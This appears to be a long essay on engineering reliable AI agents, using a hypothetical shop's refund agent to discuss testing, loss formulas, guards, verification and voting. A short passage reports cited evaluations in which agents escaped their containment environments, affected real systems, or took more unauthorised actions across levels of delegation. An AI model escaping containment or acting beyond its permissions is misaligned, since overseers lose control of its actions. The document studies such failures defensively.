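Engineers who can't wait for rare failures use accelerated testing. They might run a component at a high temperature until it fails, then use a known relation between temperature and ageing to estimate its life in normal use. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate the testing of AI systems: increasing the rate of use, supplying harder or faulty inputs, and disturbing the environment.

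The simplest approach is to increase the rate of use. The shop could run many copies of the agent on simulated requests and finish 15 million trials in days. It would still need all 15 million, and at an assumed 10 cents each they would cost $1.5 million, nearly as much as the deletion the shop is worried about. The simulated requests would also have to be as varied as real ones.

Testing on harder inputs can also reduce the number of trials needed. According to the shop's table, the agent deletes live records when it mistakes them for a test copy. Suppose it encounters a confusingly labelled copy in one request in 50,000 (another invented figure). The shop could stage that situation 300 times in an isolated system. If the agent never deletes the wrong records, its failure rate in that situation is at most 1%, and multiplying by 1/50,000 gives an overall bound of one in 5 million. Reaching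 the same bound with ordinary requests would take 15 million trials.

The calculation depends on the shop knowing how often the confusion arises, which it might estimate from its logs. It also covers only one cause of deletion, so the bound wouldn't hold if a badly worded instruction from staff could also lead the agent to delete records. And the staged situation has to be realistic enough for the agent to treat it like a real one, which is difficult. In the GAIA tests, for example, Princeton's researchers found that file paths revealed the name of the benchmark.

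Other kinds of stress are even harder to convert into a normal failure rate, because nobody has an equivalent of the relation between temperature and ageing for, say, typos in a customer's message. The shop can't use a 50-point drop under AgentChaos's faults to estimate how often its own agent will fail unless it knows how often those faults occur. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* uses a more realistic mix of faults, matched to incidents from 1,774 public software repositories. But incident reports don't record how many calls went well, so the shop can't calculate the fault rate from them.

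Accelerated tests are better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. If the agent deletes live records even once in the 300 staged trials, the shop has a good reason to reconsider the agent's permission to delete, whatever the exact failure rate.

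## Choosing between preventing failures and limiting their harm

The shop could prevent bulk deletions by taking away the refund agent's permission to delete records. It could also keep deleted records for a month so that staff can restore them, which would make a bulk deletion much less harmful. Both measures cost money, and a shop that has already paid for one gains less from the other.

### The expected loss from a failure

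The expected loss from a failure mode over a month is

L = N × p × [d × m + (1 − d) × s]

Here N is the number of uses, p is the probability of failure in each use, and d is the chance of detecting a failure in time. The loss from a failure is m if someone catches it in time and s otherwise. Prevention lowers p. Mitigation changes the terms in the brackets. An alarm raises d, a quick correction lowers m, and a cap on payments lowers s. The shop can also lower N by giving some requests to staff, but then it gets less use out of the agent.

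Suppose a checking program catches 80% of wrong refund amounts before the money is sent, and staff correct each one at a cost of $2. The other 20% still cost $30 each. The average cost per wrong amount falls from $30 to 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $30, or $7.60. With 1,000 wrong amounts a month, the monthly total falls from $30,000 to $7,600.

The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the program also holds 3% of the 99,000 correct refunds, staff review 2,970 refunds unnecessarily. This costs $5,940 and reduces the program's monthly savings from $22,400 to $16,460.

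If one measure makes a failure 90% rarer and another makes it 90% less harmful, the two together leave 1% of the original loss. For a shop losing $40,000 a month to this failure, either measure alone saves $36,000, but adding the other saves only $3,600 more. If each costs $5,000 a month, the shop should buy only one.

The 1% figure depends on the remaining failures being no worse than the ones the shop prevented. This isn't true of Leveson's pressure tank, where thicker walls make bursts rarer but more violent. It may not be true of AI either. A better model probably stops making obvious mistakes first, and the remaining ones are harder for staff to notice, so d falls along with p.

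### Four measures for the refund agent

At 100,000 requests a month, wrong amounts (mode A) cost the shop $30,000, disclosures of another customer's data (mode B) cost $20,000, and bulk deletions (mode C) cost $40,000. Mode C is the most expensive on average, although it happens only about once in four years.

| Measure | What it changes | Monthly loss before | Monthly loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
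| Compute amounts in ordinary code | p for mode A, from 1% to 0.1% | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Show the agent only the verified customer's data | p for mode B, from 0.01% to 0.0005% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Remove the agent's power to delete | p for mode C, to zero | $40,000 | $0 |
| Keep deletions reversible | Loss per bulk deletion, from $2 million to $20,000 | $40,000 | $400 |

The agent can still give the code the wrong item, and an impostor may pass the identity check, so some wrong amounts and some disclosures remain.

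Computing amounts in code also means the checking program is no longer worth buying. Only 100 wrong amounts a month remain, so the program saves $2,240 on them, but it still holds about 3,000 correct refunds, which costs almost $6,000.

Mode C has both a good preventive measure and a good way to limit harm. If the shop makes deletions reversible first, removing the agent's ability to delete saves only another $400 a month. If the agent's work includes deleting duplicate records, that saving may not cover the extra staff time needed to do it instead.

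But the shop doesn't know C's rate well, because it has probably never seen a bulk deletion. Reversible deletions keep most of their value even if the estimate is badly wrong:

| True rate of bulk deletion | Monthly loss without a restore | With a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 million requests | $4,000 | $40 |
| Once in 5 million (the estimate) | $40,000 | $400 |
| Once in 500,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 |

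If storage and software for the restore cost $500 a month, the measure is worth buying in all three cases. It also limits the loss from any single event to $20,000 and protects against deletions by careless staff or other software. Removing the agent's permission doesn't help with those deletions, but it also doesn't depend on C's rate.

A measure that only makes deletions rarer is harder to trust than one that restores deleted records, because it is harder to test. Suppose a supplier offers a new model that deletes records by mistake once in 50 million requests. By the 3/n rule, the shop would need 150 million trials without a deletion to confirm that rate. The shop can test a restore in an afternoon by deleting a copy of the records and timing how long it takes to get them back.

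The shop should run that test, because even a small chance of a failed restore can nearly double the expected loss. If one restore in 100 fails and costs the full $2 million, the average loss per deletion is 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $2 million, or $39,800, and the expected monthly loss rises from $400 to $796.

### Outages and irreversible harm

Prevention and mitigation are interchangeable when the only harm is that a system is unavailable. Availability is the share of time a system works:

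availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

Suppose the refund agent runs for 1,000 hours between failures and each repair takes ten hours. It is available for 1,000 of every 1,010 hours, or 99.0% of the time. If it ran ten times as long between failures, availability would rise to 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%. Cutting repairs from ten hours to one would raise it by the same amount, to 1,000/1,001.

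Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) made this argument for internet services in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* and recommended concentrating on repair. One reason was that engineers can measure repair times directly, while modern hardware fails so rarely that measuring the time between failures takes many years of operation. They also cited research in which users thought a site with frequent short outages was more available than one with rare long outages, even though both had the same availability.

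Candea and colleagues also explained why this works for software but not for buildings. Engineers in California have to make a building as durable as they can because they can't replace it within milliseconds if an earthquake destroys it. A program can crash and restart before anyone notices. Restarting clears many faults in ordinary software, but it wouldn't help a refund agent that misreads the same receipt every time.

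Much of what an AI agent does has effects outside the computer, and repairing the agent doesn't undo them. If a shop's agent sends a customer's new address to her violent former partner, the address is no longer secret, however quickly the shop repairs the agent. Compensation would do more to reduce the shop's legal exposure than to protect her. For this kind of harm, the shop has to make such errors less likely or catch the message before it leaves.

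It may even be right to cause an outage to avoid irreversible harm. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, compares two failures in a contacts app. Engineers should quickly fix a bug that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate for them to take the whole service down while they investigate.

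### Designing out the hazard first

A long tradition in safety engineering holds that designers should remove a hazard before trying to control it. Article 9 of the EU AI Act similarly requires feasible design measures before controls. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) groups 24 principles from the literature into four categories, and *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies those categories to machine learning.

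| Category | Engineering example | Machine learning, according to Varshney | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; no inputs that are not causes of the outcome | No power to delete records |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that can carry twice its maximum load | Training for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average | A refund limit well below what the shop can afford to lose |
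| Safe fail | A safety valve on a boiler | Declining to predict and asking a person | No refunds while the order records are unavailable |
| Procedural safeguards | Training, warnings and audits | Software that guides its users; open code and data | A weekly check of a random sample |

The best argument for removing a hazard is that removal works even if nobody knows how likely the hazard was to cause harm. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. He argues that almost all real decisions involve uncertainty, and that engineers should not ignore a danger just because they can't give it a meaningful probability.

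Varshney finds the same problem in how developers train models. Training usually minimises average error on data like the training data, so it doesn't account for unknown changes in conditions. It also relies on having many cases, whereas a medical model might see only a few patients. He considers average error good enough for choosing which news story to show first, where mistakes are minor and data plentiful, but not for medical diagnosis, loans or prison sentences. The refund agent falls into both groups, because the shop can manage wrong refund amounts by their average but not bulk deletions.

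One objection is that the hazard is often part of what makes the system useful. The shop can stop its agent from deleting records, but an agent that can't pay money can't issue refunds. A model is also much harder to make inherently safe than a set of permissions. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) described inherently safe AI as far off and focused on safe failure and safety margins instead. Varshney acknowledges that restricting a model to interpretable forms or causal inputs may reduce its accuracy under normal conditions.

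Designers who can't remove a hazard can still make it smaller. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts this as part of inherent risk management if the reduction makes the consequences tolerable. The shop's $100 refund limit reduces the hazard, lowering s in the loss formula without changing p.

Designers may also trust a preventive measure too much. As Hansson recounts, the Titanic could stay afloat with four of its hull's sixteen compartments flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a new ship whose engineers calculate such a tiny chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

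The same reasoning applies to the refund agent's deletions. A cheap backup can be worth keeping even after the shop removes the agent's permission and the calculated loss from mode C falls to zero. If there is a 1% chance that the agent still has the permission through a forgotten account, the expected loss is 1% of $40,000, or $400 a month.

Taken literally, though, Hansson's argument would justify adding safeguards indefinitely. The calculation that one set of lifeboats is enough may also be wrong, and so may the calculation for two. Designers still need some estimate of cost and benefit to decide when to stop. The argument is strongest for an extra safeguard that is cheap, works differently from the others, and protects against a very large loss.

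### Resilience instead of anticipation

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for nearly the opposite priority. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it, and held that resilience is usually the better strategy. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his ideas, describes banning a drug until its maker has proved it safe as an example of anticipation.

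His case depends largely on the limits of foresight. In *The Rise of Resilience*, Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) similarly argue that governments can't prevent every disaster because they don't know enough about the future. Deleted records can be restored whether the agent, a clerk or a software bug deleted them, but a rule against one cause of deletion works only against that cause. Money spent on preventing failures that never happen also can't be spent on recovering from the ones that do.

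However, the people harmed by a failure may not be the ones who learn from it. The shop may improve its identity checks after revealing a customer's address, but that does little for that customer. Learning is also slow when failures are rare. If bulk deletions happen once every four years, the shop may have replaced the agent several times before it has a second case to study.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms. A decade before his book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. This concession answers much of the objection and makes his disagreement with the engineers smaller than it looks, since many of their examples, such as fires and sinking ships, involve deaths. There is little evidence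 to settle the rest of the disagreement. According to Boin and colleagues, his book earned much praise but inspired little empirical work.

Resilience also takes preparation. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) assigns the prevention of failures to the period before deployment and recovery to the period after it. This division is convenient, but the shop can't restore deleted records unless it was already keeping copies. Boin and colleagues likewise stress that a rapid response to a disaster depends on earlier investment in training and resources.

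Software companies apply a version of Wildavsky's idea through error budgets. An error budget is the number of failures that a reliability target permits. In an example from Google, a service that gets 2.5 million requests a day and has a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. A team can release features faster if it has used little of its budget, but should concentrate on reliability once the budget is used up. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% the wrong target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

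Google's main argument is that each further improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and users often can't notice it because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. For a service with $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $900 if every request is equally valuable. The savings also shrink for the refund agent, where cutting the rate of wrong amounts from 1% to 0.1% saves $27,000 a month, the next tenfold cut saves $2,700, and the one after that saves $270.

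But a single budget counts every failure equally, however harmful it is. If the shop allows 1,000 failures a month, ten disclosures use only 1% of the budget, and a bulk deletion counts the same as one wrong refund. Google acknowledges that not all requests are equal, and it treats a leak of private contacts very differently from a missing picture. The shop could use an error budget for wrong amounts and investigate every disclosure separately.

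Another objection is that safeguards make people careless. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Similarly, the shop's developers might test less carefully once they know staff can undo the agent's mistakes. This matters less when the safeguard is stronger. If a restore removes 99% of the harm from each deletion, deletions would have to become 100 times as frequent to cancel the benefit. A 25% rise in failures would cancel the benefit of a warning message that removes only 20% of the harm from each failure.

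The risk that a safeguard will make people careless is therefore a reason to keep measuring the failures it makes harmless, but a weak reason to go without a strong safeguard. Preventive measures can also make people careless, as when the Titanic's owners relied too much on one.

### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Designers also have to decide how far to trust the AI component. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares two approaches. On the dependability perspective, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, which they don't have for a neural network. They should therefore trust the AI as little as possible and add simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and intervene. On the trustworthiness perspective, engineers instead try to establish confidence in the AI itself through careful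 training, analysis and testing.

The strongest argument for guards is that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Testing an airliner for even the billion flight hours in the aviation authorities' standard would take about 115,000 years. If engineers know only that a system has run for some time without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put its chance of running that long again without a failure at about 50%.

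If engineers have strong independent reasons to believe a system contains no critical faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as they tested it. They can have such reasons for a short conventional program, but probably not for a large neural network. For example, a shop can read every line of a program that compares an AI agent's refund with the order price. If the amount passes that check, it doesn't matter how the agent arrived at it.

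A guard needs information about what is happening, which can be difficult to get. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace and steer it back. A guard for a driverless car also has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes AI. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and never correctly predicted where she was going. A guard that relied on the same information would have had the same problem.

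Simple guards can avoid this dependence, but they react crudely. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs little understanding of a scene. In tests by the American Automobile Association, it worked fairly well against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. It may also brake hard for an empty cardboard box that the main system would correctly drive over.

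Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both perspectives are necessary, and they prefer a layered design. A nuclear power station, for example, has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as the last resort. The shutdown system must be extremely reliable. The limitation system can be less reliable because its main benefit is making expensive emergency shutdowns rare. In a car, a separate AI safety system could serve as the limitation system, with simple emergency braking as the last resort.

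The failure rates of such layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Two AI systems that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would then both miss only one in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any system, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence. If half of each system's misses are scenes that both get wrong, the pair misses about one pedestrian in 20,000, which is half the rate of one system alone. Engineers call failures that come from a shared weakness common-cause failures.

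The refund agent also needs both approaches. Ordinary code can check the amount, the order date and the customer's identity, but it can't tell whether a photograph shows a torn jacket. The shop therefore has to test how well the agent judges photographs and limit the loss when the agent is wrong.

Another objection to guards is that needless stops cost money. Holding a refund for review costs the shop $2 and a wrong amount costs $30, so holding refunds is worthwhile only if more than one in 15 held refunds is wrong. At first, about one in five of the refunds the checking program held was wrong, so the holds were worthwhile. After the shop moved the calculation into code, only about one in 38 was wrong, and the holds cost more than they saved.

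For a bulk deletion that nobody can reverse, however, the same arithmetic justifies a $2 review even if only one deletion in a million is a mistake. This assumes that staff read every request, but people who have approved thousands of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them. Reversible deletions avoid this problem because staff have to act only after something has gone wrong.

### How much risk may remain

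Every combination of measures leaves some risk, and people disagree about how much is acceptable. A common standard in safety regulation is "as low as reasonably practicable". It prohibits some risks, allows trivial ones, and requires people to reduce the rest until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann argues that the Act applies this standard to high-risk systems. The Act requires providers to reduce certain risks "as far as possible", which he takes to mean as far as is reasonable. Because the Act repeatedly requires "appropriate" measures and refers to the state of the art, he concludes that it can't require perfection. He also argues that the standard becomes stricter over time. For example, a biased hiring tool may be acceptable only until other providers find a way to remove the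 bias.

The wording also supports a stricter reading, because a measure can be possible, and even technically feasible, but expensive. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the same phrase to mean reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. That limit concerns the effect on patients and doesn't mention the manufacturer's costs.

Suppose the Act's high-risk rules applied to the refund agent. After the shop restricts the agent to the verified customer's data, disclosures still cost $1,000 a month. A second identity check would halve that loss, saving $500 a month, but would cost $3,000 a month. The check fails an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Under "reasonably practicable", the shop could skip it only by arguing that a cost of six times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which is debatable. Under the stricter reading, the shop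 would have to add the check unless it harmed customers, for instance by locking many out.

The reasonable reading is more workable as a general rule, because a provider could nearly always take one more measure and would never finish if it had to take them all. But this reading gives the provider an incentive to exaggerate its costs and underestimate the harm to others. The shop's $2,000 figure for a disclosure may be an example. Teichmann also argues that some residual harms, such as systematic discrimination, would probably be unacceptable because they violate people's rights.

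People may also demand more of a machine than of a person. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then the head of Volkswagen, who said that a tenfold improvement in road safety was "nowhere near good enough" for driverless cars. Germany had about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby report wide acceptance of targets 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Diess was probably right about the public reaction. But if driverless cars could cut deaths to 320, about 2,880 more people would die in each year spent waiting for a better system.

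### Which measure to choose first

The following table gives a starting point for each failure mode. "Time to act" is the time between detecting a failure and the harm becoming serious.

| Severity | Reversible? | Detectable? | Time to act | Cause known? | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Enough | Yes or no | Correct failures as they occur; prevent them where that costs less |
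| Low | Yes | Rarely | Any | Yes | Prevent the failure; check random samples |
| High | Yes | Yes | Enough | Yes or no | Make recovery fast and test it; then add cheap prevention |
| High | No | Yes | Enough | Yes | Remove the hazard; otherwise hold the action for approval |
| High | No | Yes | Too little | Yes | Remove the hazard; otherwise use an automatic guard |
| High | No | Rarely | Any | Yes | Remove the hazard, or do not deploy |
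| High | No | Any | Any | No | Restrict what the system can do, or do not deploy |

Wrong refunds belong in the top row if customers complain about them. They belong in the second row if the agent slightly underpays customers who never check, and the shop then has to look for the errors itself. Bulk deletions move from an irreversible row to a reversible one once the shop can reliably restore the deleted data, and adding that ability is often the cheapest improvement available. Disclosures stay in the irreversible rows whatever the shop does afterwards.

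The bottom row is the hardest to apply, because a designer can't list failures that nobody has thought of. It mainly concerns new systems with broad powers. The shop might not know how an agent with access to its bank account could go wrong, but it can limit the loss from any cause by keeping most of its money in a different account.

When no measure is good enough, the AI Act keeps a high-risk system off the market. Dean and colleagues note that fairness researchers have considered refusing facial recognition altogether, because the stakes may be too high for developers to improve it safely through trial and error. Designers can also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing the road, so it no longer needs sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

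Not deploying an agent has drawbacks too, since someone or something else has to do the work. If staff get 2% of refund amounts wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, using staff instead of the agent doubles the number of wrong refunds. But the same staff may almost never reveal a customer's address to the wrong person. The shop could then let the agent calculate refunds without giving it any addresses, and have staff handle the messages that contain addresses.

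## Measures that prevent failures

The shop can prevent failures in four ways, listed here roughly from most to least dependable. It can remove some of the refund agent's permissions, prove that a component behaves as required, improve the training, or run the agent several times and take a vote. The agent can't take an action it has no permission for, whatever its model outputs, and a proof holds for every input it covers. Better training makes failures rarer but doesn't rule them out, and voting helps only if the runs make different mistakes.

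### Narrowing the task

An agent can't misuse an ability it doesn't have. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted program. Designers have to turn the written rules into permissions and into checks by separate software that the agent can't override. For example, the shop's instruction never to pay more than $100 works only if the model follows it, so the payment service should reject larger amounts from the agent's account.

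This is engineering advice, not an experimental result. It doesn't need an experiment to support it, because an agent without a delete command can't delete, but the shop does need to test whether the restriction is in place. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations, run with reduced safeguards, in which agents escaped the environments meant to contain them or used an open network connection to affect real systems. They also cite experiments with hierarchies of agents, some of which found that unauthorised actions became more common as work passed through more levels of delegation, even though the agents completed more tasks. Removing the refund agent's own delete permission therefore isn't enough if it can ask a bookkeeping agent to delete a record.

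A fixed output format also restricts what an agent can do. The refund agent could be limited to returning an order number, an item number and one of three decisions: pay, refuse or pass to staff. A program would then write to the customer from a template. The agent couldn't put another customer's address in the message, because its output would have no field for one.

Software can enforce a format while the model is writing by excluding any word that would break it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as reliable, but the content can still be wrong. For example, "pay" is a valid entry even when the shop owes nothing. Enforcing the format can also hide signs of confused reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues found in their experiments that badly formatted answers often came from such reasoning, so they discarded these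 answers instead of repairing them. The option to pass a request to staff also matters, because without it the agent would have to choose between paying and refusing even when it couldn't read the receipt.

Exact calculations, such as refund amounts, belong in ordinary code, which gives the same result every time. This works only when somebody can write down the rule. Nobody can write down a rule for recognizing torn jackets in photographs, so a shop needs a neural network for that task.

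### Proving properties of a neural network

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as showing a torn jacket. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, might show that the classification stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates a guaranteed range for every later value in the network. If the score for "torn" is certain to stay above all the others, the property holds. Often the calculated ranges are too wide to settle the question. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and part of the network computes x − x. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. If it splits the range of x in half and checks each half separately,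 it gets −0.5 to 0.5. Better verifiers also track how values depend on each other. They keep splitting ranges until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. Large networks and wide input ranges can require an enormous number of splits.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

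The winner's results on five sets of problems show how much difficulty varies:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
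| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the collision avoidance networks, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems only a single pixel changes. The vision transformers are tiny and deliberately shallow and narrow, but they contain the same kind of layers as language models, and these layers are harder to analyse.

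A proof also covers less than people may assume. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the image changes correspond to moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about small colour changes in a photograph of a jacket doesn't apply to a photograph taken from another angle or a doctored one. Most of the problems also concern a network on its own, though Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for networks that control a moving system, where each output affects the next input.

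Verifiers also have bugs, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, and received full points. Its proofs may be correct, but the problems' designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can matter when two scores are almost equal.

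These methods are far from being able to verify language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 inputs that are ten pieces long. A proof is feasible only if the inputs have a simple structure that the verifier can exploit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proved a property about closing quotation marks at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covered only a declared set of prompts and a specially constructed version of the model, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

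The shop can therefore prove properties of the payment program around its agent, and perhaps of a small photograph classifier. It can't prove that the agent will follow the refund rules, so it has to rely on less certain methods for that.

### Better data and training

Saria and Subbaswamy point out that a model can do very badly on a small group of cases while its average accuracy stays high. Suppose one refund request in 2,000 involves recalled goods. A random sample of 10,000 training examples contains about five such requests. If the agent gets half of these requests wrong, its overall error rate rises by only 0.025 percentage points, which the shop would probably not notice.

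Developers can measure performance on each important group separately and collect more examples for the groups where it is poor. If they don't know which groups matter, they can sort the data into clusters of similar cases and look for clusters with few examples. However, more data helps only if it contains the necessary information. For example, more photographs of torn jackets won't help a model determine whether the customer or the courier tore them.

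Developers can also train a model on varied versions of the same input. For the refund agent, these might include misspelled and reworded requests. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training example that is most likely to cause an error, and the model then learns from the changed example.

The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition often failed verification even after adversarial training. One of their tasks was to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all of them. A classifier passed if it gave the right answer everywhere in the box. Although the designers had used adversarial training on these same boxes, the best verifiers found a counterexample in 61% of the problems. The failure rate on real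 sentences is probably lower, because many points in a box don't correspond to anything a person would write.

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including guaranteed ranges, like those a verifier calculates, in the training goal. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used it to train networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. For each network, Ladner and colleagues report the share of unaltered images it classified correctly and its certified accuracy, which is the share it classified correctly and for which a verifier proved that no permitted change would alter the answer.

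| Permitted change per colour value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Robustness reduced accuracy on normal photographs. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of these images right, but the networks trained to withstand changes of 8 steps got fewer than 60% right. A shop would rarely accept that many errors in return for protection against slight changes in colour.

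For changes of 2 steps, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but some of the difference may be due to the verifier, which ran out of time on more than twice as many of the wide network's images. If most of those images are safe, the wide network could be more robust than the standard one.

Training of this kind protects only against the variations that developers have chosen. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a way to choose them more systematically. Developers draw a diagram of what causes what in the data, mark the relationships that may change in a new place, and build a model whose predictions don't depend on those relationships. For the pneumonia model, they would mark the link between the hospital and the rate of pneumonia. The model would then lose a cue that helped it at the hospitals where it was trained, so its accuracy there might fall. The method also requires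 developers to anticipate which relationships may change.

### Redundancy and voting

If a model makes only occasional mistakes, running it several times and comparing the answers can remove most of them. Meyerson and colleagues accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. That is true of every such pair, which gives

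error per step = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If each attempt is right 99% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 99:

| Required lead (k) | Error per step | Chance of a million steps without an error | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from three votes to four increases the cost by about a third and makes errors 99 times rarer. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks remain affordable.

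Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests from 2025, leading models had to produce the whole sequence themselves and almost always failed with more than six disks.

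The system used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system required a lead of three votes to accept an answer, and it discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

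Discarding doubtful answers probably helped. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 answers longer than about 700 word pieces. Long and malformed answers also tended to come from the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened much more often when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired their format. Even with doubtful answers discarded, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

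The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every step had one right answer, so a program could count votes by finding exact matches. The position contained all the information a call needed, and the prompt supplied the strategy. The researchers also knew every answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the model and the required lead before they paid for the full run. As they acknowledge, an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but they used it to study long tasks. Their early attempts to extend the method to multiplying large numbers were promising.

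Dividing the task into single moves was essential, because two calls that each had to produce 1,000 moves would rarely agree on the whole sequence. At 99% accuracy per move, the formula in the study implies a cost about 23,000 times as high as with single moves. Many real tasks are hard to divide so finely because the next step depends on a judgement about the whole task.

Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer at every step. If the refund agent reads a certain kind of receipt correctly only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate to 23%. The shop also has to hold the vote before it sends any money, because otherwise each agent could pay the customer separately.

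### Errors that several systems share

The calculations above assume independent errors, so they leave out common-cause failures. If two checkers each err with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both err is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

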